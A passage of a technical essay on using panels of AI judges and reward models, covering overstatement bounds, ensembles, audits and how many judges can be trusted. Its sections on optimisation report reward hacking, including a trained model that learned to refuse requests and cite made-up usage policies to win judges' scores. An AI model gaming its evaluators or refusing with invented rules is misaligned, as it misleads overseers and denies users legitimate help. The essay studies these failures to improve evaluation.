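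A flaw can therefore stay hidden until optimisation reaches it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge engineered to accept every maths answer that left out the usual box around the final result. The model in training began to exploit this only at step 150 of 300, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, and this made the judge useless. In another run with the same judge, the starting model had not been primed to write such answers. It produced only 5 among 76,800 and never exploited the flaw.

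*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a similar change in medical consultations. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answers when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training, this share rose to nearly half. The disagreement doesn't prove that DeepSeek was right, but when judges compared whole answers without criteria, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes more generally that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs that optimisation leads to, and that a good fit to existing labels doesn't guarantee this.

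### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimise against a panel. A model writes N answers to the same question, the panel scores them all, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. This involves no training, so its effect is easier to analyse.

Let z<sub>i</sub> be the error in the panel's average score for answer i. The panel cannot overstate the chosen answer by more than the largest of the N errors, and Afrin and Shihab limit how large that is on average. They assume that the errors average zero and that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. For any positive number t,

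e<sup>t·E[max z]</sup> ≤ E[e<sup>t·max z</sup>] ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> E[e<sup>t·z<sub>i</sub></sup>] ≤ N e<sup>t²v/2</sup>.

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max z] ≤ (log N)/t + tv/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log N/v), so

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log N).

The variance v comes from the formula in the previous section, σ²[1 + (K − 1)r]/K. The table uses judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Its last column gives the actual expected overstatement if the answers' true quality also has a standard deviation of 1 and everything follows a bell curve.

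| Panel | v | Bound, N = 16 | Bound, N = 256 | Expected overstatement, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 0.11 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.58 |

Correlation doubles the bound on the overstatement for nine judges. The actual overstatement is well below this bound because the highest-scoring answer seldom has the largest error. A constant bias does not affect the choice, but a shared error that varies from answer to answer does.

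In the bell-curve calculation, more search never makes the chosen answer worse. With errors correlated at 0.39, choosing among 16 answers raises true quality by 1.46 on average, compared with 1.68 when errors are independent. But researchers often see true quality rise at first and then fall as optimisation continues. This could happen if errors are far larger on a few rare answers, such as answers containing invented guidelines. The bell-curve assumption rules out such errors.

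Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as long as the errors still average zero given everything tried so far. They warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the model towards answers where the judges are no longer calibrated.

### Tests with real reward models

In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among 32 answers and measured quality with a separate reward model. They compared one judge with a panel of four that included it, using answers from two small models. On a standardised scale, the panel cut the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The chosen answers improved less, with their shortfall from the best available answer falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges had only about 1.5 effective votes. The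 experiment tested just one panel of four, so some of the gain may also be due to which judges joined.

A second experiment used maths problems with known answers, which avoided the imperfect measure of quality, and tested every possible panel from a pool of five judges, so the results didn't depend on the choice of panel. A very small model attempted each of 120 test problems 32 times, and at least one attempt was correct on 44 of them. Selecting by the average score of all five judges found a correct attempt on 12 problems, selecting by the minimum score on 13, and selecting by the best single judge's score on 9. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The full panel's average advantage over a single judge was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Every rule found a correct attempt on fewer than a third of the 44 problems.

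Afrin and Shihab also propose using labelled pairs of answers to certify a limit on the panel's error. With 80 pairs, the certificate was uninformative in all 855 settings they tried. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Medians and minimums under search

The √(2v log N) bound applies to averages, weighted or not. For rules based on the order of the scores, the counting argument behind the trimmed range gives a guarantee that does not depend on N. If at least k judges are within τ of an answer's true quality, the k-th lowest score overstates that quality by at most τ. The k-th lowest score is the minimum when k = 1, and the median when there are seven judges and k = 4.

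If the assumption holds for every candidate answer, the k-th lowest score never overstates quality by more than τ, however many answers are searched. When k is more than half of K, that score also understates quality by at most τ, so the chosen answer is within 2τ of the best one available. When k is half of K or less, the limit on overstatement still holds, but untrusted judges can prevent a good answer from being chosen by scoring it too low.

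Because the condition must hold for every candidate, the relevant k is the lowest count of trusted judges on any of the N answers, which can fall but not rise as N grows. In the earlier example, the median is safe as long as no candidate cites an invented guideline. With 500 candidates, at least one almost certainly does, and then only the lowest or second-lowest score is sure not to overstate that answer's quality.

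Two studies from 2023 tested rules for combining scores in practice. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the training labels and the measure of true quality. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, then used the five models' combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. When they combined the scores by averaging, true quality eventually fell as the number of answers grew. It did not fall when they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

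In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. The experiment favoured panels because the labels were flipped at random, leaving no systematic bias in them for the five reward models to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and got a less encouraging result. Panels were more robust than single reward models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but some faults remained because all the members shared them. Models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, while those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

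Eisenstein and colleagues also tested the median directly under selection, which few studies have done. The median did about as well as the average or slightly worse, and the minimum did worst overall. The minimum's good results in the study by Coste and colleagues therefore do not hold for every panel. Taking the minimum protects against a few members that greatly overrate an answer, but it also lets the harshest or noisiest member set the panel's score.

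Reward models pose a further problem for rules based on order, such as the median. Developers usually train them on comparisons, which determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a question and fit the data equally well. Suppose two of three reward models prefer answer A to answer B by 1 point, and the third prefers B by 3. If each model's two scores are centred on zero, the medians are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the second's changes the medians to −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B. B now wins because both medians are the third model's scores. The average favours B in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this problem by penalising reward models during training if their scores for a pair of answers did not add up to about zero.

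### Training on the panel's score

Training can push a model much further than selection can. Developers usually reward high scores and penalise drift from the original model, with a weight λ that sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of such training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by

e<sup>r(y)/λ</sup>,

where r(y) is the panel's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as the panel grows. If its members are independent draws from some population of reward models, the trained model's true quality approaches that of a model trained on the population's average score. If the average is unbiased, a large panel is as good as a perfect judge. If the members share a bias, the result is the model that is best for the biased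 average.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a trick that adds 2 points to every judge's score and nothing to quality, and that all answers are otherwise equal. After ideal training, the trick appears in 7% of answers if λ = 1, 36% if λ = 0.5 and 97% if λ = 0.25, regardless of the number of judges.

Experiments also show that variety among judges is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators from different families, including the model itself. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose at first and then declined, while its reward from the panel kept rising.

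A model can even learn to fool judges that had no part in its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B against a small judge that had learned to copy the reasoning of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The model learned to refuse the request, quote a made-up usage policy that fitted it, and then state that the refusal was appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores, which is perhaps unsurprising given this link between the judges. But the strategy also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

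Adding GPT-4.1 to a panel would therefore not have raised k on these answers. Ordinary accuracy tests also did not predict which judges would remain reliable when used in training. Liu and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, judges that reason before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than judges that do not. Yet models trained with the non-reasoning judges saw their scores from gpt-oss-120b fall, while models trained with the reasoning judges scored very well by deceiving gpt-oss-120b.

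Panels can also produce a weaker model than a single judge, for reasons unrelated to exploitation. In *EvoLM* (2026), five ways of combining five small judges, including averaging and majority voting, produced models that scored 66.2% to 67.7% across a set of benchmarks, while training with one judge produced a model that scored 69.3%. *EvoLM* suggests this happened because the judges used the scale differently, which made the training signal less clear.

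*Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) also found that a plain average did not beat the best single judge. The paper's method did beat the best single judge on two benchmarks, by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving answers out of training when the judges disagreed strongly. Answers that fool all the judges still stay in training, because the exclusion rule removes only those that fool some of them.

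The rule for combining judges can itself create a bad incentive. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study pairs of rewards with different aims, such as correctness and brevity. They prove that, in a simplified model of training, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for satisfying either one alone leads to behaviour that satisfies the easier one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the sum of both rewards solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity earned credit only for correct answers. Judges that all assess the same quality are a different case, but averaging their scores has a similar weakness, since it rewards a model for pleasing whichever judge is easiest to please. The theorem does not apply to taking the minimum score, which gives no credit for satisfying only one of two.

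Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, prove a guarantee for a method based on the minimum. They split the preference data into separate parts and train one model on each. The combined system favours an answer only if every model gives it a reasonable probability. For a finite set of questions and answers, they prove that this system competes with any model whose typical answers the data cover well. The proof assumes that all the labels reflect one true reward, so the guarantee covers errors caused by too little data but not bias in the labels.

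### Raters who respond to the rule

Like a model in training, the people who supply a panel's scores can react to how the panel combines them. Human raters may exaggerate to get the result they want, and so might a company that supplies a judge and also has a model in the ranking. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for K raters who want different things from the same AI model. It calls a rule strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

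Rules that maximise the raters' total satisfaction fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, two raters judge answers on two features. The first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second likes it, their reports on feature 2 cancel out and B wins. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

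Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with K raters, any strategyproof rule achieves in the worst case at most 1/K of the best possible total satisfaction, or a seventh for seven raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter's favourite may be bad for everyone else, and those two options may be worthless to everyone.

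Their alternative, the "pessimistic median", gives up some generality to avoid this loss. It fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features, and takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Because the weights are only estimates, it scores each model by its lowest reward under any medians compatible with the data, then chooses the model with the highest score.

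The method assumes that an AI model can vary each feature independently, for example by being brief and formal or brief and informal. With accurate weights and an odd number of raters, the median then works as a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. A rater who already wants more brevity gains nothing by exaggerating that preference. With estimated weights, a rater can still gain a little from lying, but the gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater.

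The loss in total satisfaction has two parts. The first reflects the gap between the median and the average of what raters want, and is proportional to √(d/K), so it shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimation error and is proportional to K√(d/n), so a larger panel needs more comparisons from each rater. The estimation error remains even if all the raters want the same thing, which is the case closest to a panel of judges scoring one true quality.

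The guarantee limits what a single rater can gain by lying. It does not stop four of seven raters from deciding the direction of a feature if they share a bias, and it gives an honest but mistaken judge no reason to change its scores.

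## How could the number of trusted judges be justified before the scores are seen?

An analyst who writes "at least four of these seven judges are trusted" must add four details before evidence could support the claim. The first is the kind of item, because a judge may be reliable on short answers and unreliable on long ones. The second is a maximum error rate, such as a false-approval rate below 5%, and the third is a confidence level. The fourth is how much anyone has searched or trained for high scores from this panel, since that changes which answers the judges see.

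A full version might read: "With 95% confidence, at least four of the seven judges approve fewer than 5% of invalid comments for beginner programmers, when the comments are written by models not trained or selected using this panel." Geneticists base their version of this claim on what they know about the variants. For judges, the evidence can come from tests on items with known answers, from how the analyst picked the judges, or from a probability model of how judges fail.

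### Testing judges on known answers

Suppose experts collect a random sample of n bad answers of the stated kind, and a judge rejects all of them. A judge that wrongly approves at least 5% of such answers would reject all n with probability at most 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which drops below 5% at n = 59. So if a judge rejects all 59 answers in such a sample, its false-approval rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence.

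With seven judges, at least one untrusted judge is more likely to pass the audit by luck, so the audit must be longer, by an amount that depends on the claim.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Bad answers needed, with no false approvals |
|---|---|
| One judge, named beforehand, is trusted | 59 |
| At least four of seven judges are trusted | 86, for any four judges |
| Every judge that passes is trusted | 97 |

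For the last row, each of the seven judges may have a chance of at most 5%/7 = 0.71% of passing by luck. The middle row uses a test by Benjamini and Heller, described in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021). It checks whether at least a given number of claims are true, without identifying which. If only three judges are trusted, four can pass only if at least one of the other four passes by luck. Each of those four may have a 5%/4 = 1.25% chance of doing so, and 0.95<sup>86</sup> is just below that. The judges can all read the same answers because adding up these chances does not require their errors to be independent.

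The analyst can also use the audit to choose k. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) explains that testing "at least one", then "at least two", and so on gives a lower confidence limit for the count. The first of these tests already needs 97 answers.

Such an audit can easily understate k, because even a good judge can fail it. A judge that wrongly approves 1% of bad answers has only a 42% chance of getting through 86 of them without a mistake. At a tolerance of 5%, none of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback would pass, so k for that panel is zero. The best of them at catching invalid feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of it, so it would wrongly approve about 27 of 59 invalid comments.

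Finding enough bad answers also takes time. Only about 7.5% of the feedback in that study was invalid, so collecting 86 invalid comments would require labelling about 1,130 comments. At the speed of the study's annotators, this would take around 45 hours. Planting errors in good answers is quicker, but judges may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

A panel with four certified judges can approve bad answers more often than any of those four does. Suppose the panel approves an answer with four votes, and the three untrusted judges approve everything. A single mistake by any of the four trusted judges then lets a bad answer through. If each makes mistakes on just under 5% of bad answers, the panel may approve almost 20% of them. An analyst can instead test the panel's combined verdict on 59 bad answers. Finding no false approvals would show that the panel's false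 approval rate is below 5%, and that rate includes any errors the judges share.

If the voting rule is fixed and the new items are just like the audited ones, testing the whole panel is simpler than establishing k, the number of trusted judges. The count becomes useful when the new items may differ somewhat, because some judges that passed the audit may fail on them. If all seven judges pass and the analyst sets k at 4, the analyst allows for three of them to fail on the new items without predicting which ones.

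### What audits can do that genetics cannot

Researchers who use instruments have no equivalent test, because it would require knowing the true effect of weight on blood pressure, which is what they use the instruments to estimate. A judge can be tested because it scores thousands of separate items, and experts can determine the correct answer for some of them.

The advantage is smaller when the goal is to estimate an average. Suppose a judge and the experts disagree on 20% of comparisons between two models, and the disagreements favour each model equally often. An audit would need at least 600 expert verdicts to show with 95% confidence that the judge's bias in the win rate is under 3 points, and about 2,400 to have a 90% chance of showing this. But those 2,400 verdicts would be enough to estimate the win rate to within 2 points without any AI judges. The audit saves work only if the analyst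 can reuse its result for other models.

Reuse is risky because different models produce different kinds of answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies judges that decide whether AI agents have completed a task. Analysts often measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's success rate. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successes and 90% of failures in the audit. For a new agent that takes more steps, it still recognises 90% of failures but only 70% of successes. If that agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, the judge passes it on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. The standard correction then gives (0.46 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 45%, which is 15 points too low.

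Drops of this size happen with real judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes in the shortest third of task records but only 18 to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but these judges could count as trusted for short records and not for long ones. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts, even though it used the judge's exact average error rates.

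Defining item types more narrowly makes each audit more relevant but requires more audits. Ameur and colleagues divided tasks into 48 types by length, subject and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each type. The types that met this standard covered 21% of the agents' work with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Five failures per type is also far fewer than the 59 bad answers needed to certify one judge at 5%.

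Some tasks are too hard for people to check, so no audit of the right kind exists. If nothing is known about the judges on a fifth of the items, the true success rate on those items could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which adds 20 points to the width of the overall range. Ameur and colleagues give an example in which the audited items contribute 44.5 points, so the overall rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge worked as well on the unchecked items as on the others gave 43.1%, which is outside the range. When people cannot check the work, the evidence for k has to come from easier tasks, and the judges may not be equally reliable on both.

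Optimisation causes a similar gap. In the earlier example, most judges overrated the 1 answer in 200 that cited an invented guideline. A random sample of 59 answers has a 74% chance of containing none of these, so an audit of ordinary answers would usually miss the problem. If developers will use the panel to select or train a model, the audit should draw on the answers that selection or training favours. Further training can change the answers again, so the claim must include the point at which optimisation stopped.

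### A small number of human ratings

Instead of using human labels to certify the judges, an analyst can use them to correct the result directly. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the items being evaluated. Let m<sub>i</sub> be the chance, predicted from the judges' verdicts, that a person would approve answer i. Let φ<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the analyst selects this answer for checking, and let R<sub>i</sub> be 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. If Y<sub>i</sub> is the person's verdict (1 for approval), the estimate is the average over all answers of

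m<sub>i</sub> + (R<sub>i</sub>/φ<sub>i</sub>)(Y<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose the judges' verdicts imply an approval rate of 80%. People check a random tenth of the answers, and their approval rate is 6 points lower than predicted for those answers. The estimate is then about 74%. Because R<sub>i</sub>/φ<sub>i</sub> equals 1 on average, errors in the predictions cancel out, however biased the judges are. In the four-agent comparison, this method was off by less than 0.3 points on average for every agent.

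*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method on simulated judges that all favour approval, make strongly correlated errors, or fail together on about 8% of items. The method's intervals stayed valid in all three cases. Better judges reduce the number of human labels needed, but the guarantee does not depend on judge quality, so the method needs no assumption about k.

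Analysts who check results as the labels come in need methods designed for repeated checking. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, when a standard 95% interval was recalculated after each of 3,000 items, there was only a 54% chance that all the intervals contained the true value. With an interval designed for continuous checking, the chance was 99.5%, though the interval was wider. Similarly, an analyst who audits a judge by drawing new samples of 59 answers until the judge passes cannot claim 95% confidence in the result.

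Other methods use an anchor differently. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for factual claims on which a panel's agreement is likely to be a shared mistake, and sends risky approvals to be checked against evidence.

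Human ratings can also compensate for a low k. The method by Steinhardt and colleagues assumes in advance that a share α of the raters is reliable. It finds groups of like-minded raters and uses the manager's own ratings to pick the right group. If α is below one half, the manager's ratings are essential. The unreliable raters could copy the reliable raters' scores but shuffle the items, so that the best item gets the score of, say, the fifth best. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and the manager could tell them apart only by using an outside rating.

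Being cautious about α costs the manager very little. To find the best share β of the items with an average loss of quality of at most ε, the manager needs a number of ratings proportional to

log(1/(αβε))/(βε²).

Halving α adds few ratings for the manager, because α appears only inside the logarithm. Each rater, however, must provide eight times as many ratings, because the raters' work grows with 1/α³. AI judges can provide the extra ratings cheaply, so lowering α is worthwhile if the reliable judges make independent errors, as the proof assumes. The manager's ratings can be noisy as long as they are right on average, so the method suits open-ended work with no answer key. The manager should rate the items after the raters have finished, so that dishonest raters cannot adapt to the manager's choices.

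### Choosing judges that differ

An analyst might hope to support a higher k by picking judges that are unlikely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how differently two models write, using file compression. If two texts have a similar structure, a program can compress them together into a file not much larger than either compressed alone. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the size of both texts compressed together. The distance between them is

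[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y)).

If two answers compress to 1,000 and 800 bytes separately and 1,500 bytes together, the distance is (1,500 − 800)/1,000 = 0.7. Tieman and Markou then shuffle the bytes within each answer and measure again to estimate how much of the distance comes from length and the mix of characters. They remove that part statistically, and the remaining distance depends on the order in which the models arranged their answers.

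They applied this to answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after accounting for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. This association is modest, accounting for only about 5% of the remaining variation. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with two better measures of similarity in meaning.

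Diversity had a small benefit for groups of five models. The 200 most diverse groups, out of 501,942, gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 for groups of similar ability. Correct majority answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. Requiring four votes out of five made the diverse groups answer fewer questions, but they were no more likely to be right when they did answer.

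These models answered questions with fixed correct answers, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to judging. Even if it does, diversity can only make a failure of the whole panel somewhat less likely. It cannot establish k by itself, because seven very different judges may all be untrusted.

### Putting a probability on k

The effect of such a failure is easy to calculate. Suppose each of seven judges has an 80% chance of being sound on a new kind of item, meaning that its bias there is within the tolerance. This differs from being right about 80% of the items. If the judges are sound or unsound independently, the chance that at least four are sound is

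Σ<sub>i=4 to 7</sub> C(7, i) × 0.8<sup>i</sup> × 0.2<sup>7−i</sup> = 0.967,

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges from seven.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something makes all seven judges unsound, such as a misleading style they all learned to prefer. Each judge's overall chance of being sound stays at 80% if its chance is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 when this shared failure doesn't occur. The overall chance that at least four are sound then falls to about 0.90.

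| Sound judges (at least) | Independent | With a 10% chance of a common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.869 |
| 6 | 0.577 | 0.740 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.395 |

If the judges fail independently, lowering k from 4 to 3 raises the probability that the assumption holds by almost 3 percentage points. With a common failure, the same step adds less than half a point, and no choice of k can raise the probability above 0.90. As with instruments that are all valid or all invalid together, a lower k makes the answer vaguer but hardly any safer. However, the assumption is more likely to hold at high values of k than with independent judges, because most of the failures happen together.

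Anyone who claims 95% confidence in k must therefore believe that the chance of a common failure is below 5%. Evidence for this must come from many kinds of task, because one audit covers only one kind. It would be enough for experts to audit the panel on 59 randomly chosen kinds of task and find no common failure. No published study of judges comes near this. Choosing diverse judges would help only slightly. If it cut the chance of a common failure by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, the probability of at least four sound judges would rise from 0.896 to 0.905.

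The 80% figure also needs a source, and the natural one is the share of similar judges that passed earlier audits on similar tasks. That share would be zero for the programming feedback studied by Jain and colleagues, but it could be high on other tasks. Without such audits, an analyst is choosing the number by intuition, and the 0.967, although it looks precise, is then no better founded than a direct guess at k.

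### Tests that can refute k

The scores can later show that k was too high. The 2024 review by Kang and colleagues describes the usual check for instruments. Set B failed it because no cluster contained more than half of the ratios. *Causal Inference for Nonlinear Outcome Models with Possibly Invalid Instrumental Variables* (Li and Guo, 2022) runs this check with the voting procedure described earlier. The majority rule fails if half of the candidates or fewer get votes from more than half of the candidates.

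The same test works on judges' average scores, except that two trusted judges may differ by up to twice the tolerance, plus noise. A panel with few scored items can pass just because the noise allowance is large. A cluster of instruments that share a bias also passes, as set C showed, which is why Li and Guo call their test partial.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a formula from Chen and colleagues provides a similar test. Suppose a trusted judge approves at least a share a of good answers and rejects at least a share b of bad ones. If it approves a share w of all answers, the true share of good answers must lie between

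(w + b − 1)/b and w/a,

or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range. With a = b = 0.95, a judge that approves 80% of answers implies that between 78.9% and 84.2% are good. A judge that approves 60% implies 57.9% to 63.2%. The ranges do not overlap, so at most one of these judges is trusted, assuming there are enough answers to ignore noise. With seven judges, the largest number of ranges that share a common value is the highest k the approval rates allow.

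*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses similar logic to build alarms that need no statistical assumptions. In its example, two graders compared 25 pairs of answers. GPT-4 preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. The other grader, a group of researchers, preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties.

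The two graders, GPT-4 and the researchers, cannot both have been right about more than two-thirds of the pairs in each category, whatever the correct answers are. If they had been, the first answer could be better in at most 5 pairs, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. The second answer could be better in at most 14, because the researchers chose it 10 times. At most 4 pairs could be ties, because GPT-4 called 3. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there were 25.

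In a second paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%, but the counts do not support this figure. If the first answer were truly better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both graders could be right about at least two-thirds of every category, so the alarm can prove a fault only if the required accuracy is above two-thirds. It would have missed a serious problem here, since GPT-4 was right about only 14% of the pairs that other human experts called ties.

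Corrada-Emmanuel compares this kind of alarm to a smoke alarm because it warns that something is wrong without locating the cause. The fault may lie with any of the judges, or with the test itself if the items have no single correct answer. Unlike a smoke alarm, it never goes off when all the judges meet the standard and the items have correct answers. It also does not go off when judges agree on the same wrong answers, because their agreement would look the same if they were all right. It refutes a claim that at least k judges are trusted only if it goes off for every possible set of k judges.

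### Is k only a guess with a number attached?

Combining judges without an audit involves guessing how many can be trusted, whether or not the analyst states the number. For example, a majority vote of seven judges protects against biased members only if at least four are trusted. Writing the guess as "k = 4" could make it look like a measurement, but stating k, the tolerance and the kind of item lets other people test the claim with new audits and see whether the scores contradict it.

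This reply is right about disagreement but wrong about shared bias, which can pass every test in the previous subsection. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows that this danger is real, with a 9.1% error rate on unanimous verdicts. An analyst can also avoid refutation by choosing a wide tolerance. In the first section's example, where scores run from 5.8 to 9.0, a tolerance of 1.6 points makes all seven judges compatible with a true quality of 7.4. The analyst therefore has to fix the tolerance before seeing the scores too.

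A choice of k justifies a confidence level only if an audit of similar items supports that choice. Without an audit, it is sensible to treat k as a sensitivity parameter and report the result for every value, as Kang and colleagues suggest for instruments. Ameur and colleagues apply a similar rule to assumptions about correlated errors. They require the limit on the correlation to come from human labels, tests on altered items, or a range registered in advance. Otherwise, they recommend showing how the estimate changes with the assumption and not certifying any ranking. In one of their simulated examples, the true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independent errors gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the actual correlation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%.

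### A worked report for one panel

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new customer-service model is better than the old one, meaning that experts would prefer its answers in more than half of comparisons. Seven judges will compare the two models' answers to 5,000 questions. Before the judging starts, the company records this plan.

- **Items:** ordinary customer questions, in English, answered once by each model.
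- **Tolerance:** a trusted judge's bias in the win rate is at most 3 percentage points.
- **Optimisation:** nobody has used these judges to train either model or to select its answers.
- **Trusted judges:** at least four of seven. On 3,000 comparisons of earlier models, expert verdicts showed that every judge was within the tolerance. Setting k at 4 allows for three judges to fail on the new models.
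- **Confidence:** about 85%. The company gives each judge an 80% chance of staying within the tolerance, with a 10% chance that all seven fail together, so the probability of at least four sound judges is 0.90. It subtracts 5 points for sampling noise.

The judges then give the new model win rates of 44%, 45%, 56%, 57%, 59%, 61% and 72%. With 5,000 questions, we can be 95% confident that noise moves none of the seven rates by 2 points or more. A trusted judge's figure should therefore be within 5 points of the true win rate. The table lists every value within 5 points of at least k judges' figures.

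| k | Possible true win rates | Is the new model better? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 | None | Refuted: the judges disagree too much |
| **4 (planned)** | **56 to 61%** | **Yes** |
| 3 | 54 to 62% | Yes |
| 2 | 40 to 49%, or 52 to 64% | Undecided |
| 1 | 39 to 50%, 51 to 66%, or 67 to 77% | Undecided |

The company can report that the new model is better if at least three of the seven judges are trusted, one fewer than the four it planned for. Readers who doubt that even three are trusted can see which assumption to challenge. The extra margin adds almost nothing to the stated confidence because the main risk is that all the judges have failed together, which would undermine the verdict equally at k = 3 and k = 4.

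The verdict is more sensitive to the tolerance. If trusted judges could be biased by up to 5 points instead of 3, win rates of 50 to 51% would also be compatible with the four judges at 44%, 45%, 56% and 57%. The company could then no longer rule out a tie at its planned k. The three outlying judges had all passed the earlier audit, so something about the new model's answers has probably changed how they score. Expert verdicts on a random sample of the new comparisons would show whether those three or the other four are wrong.
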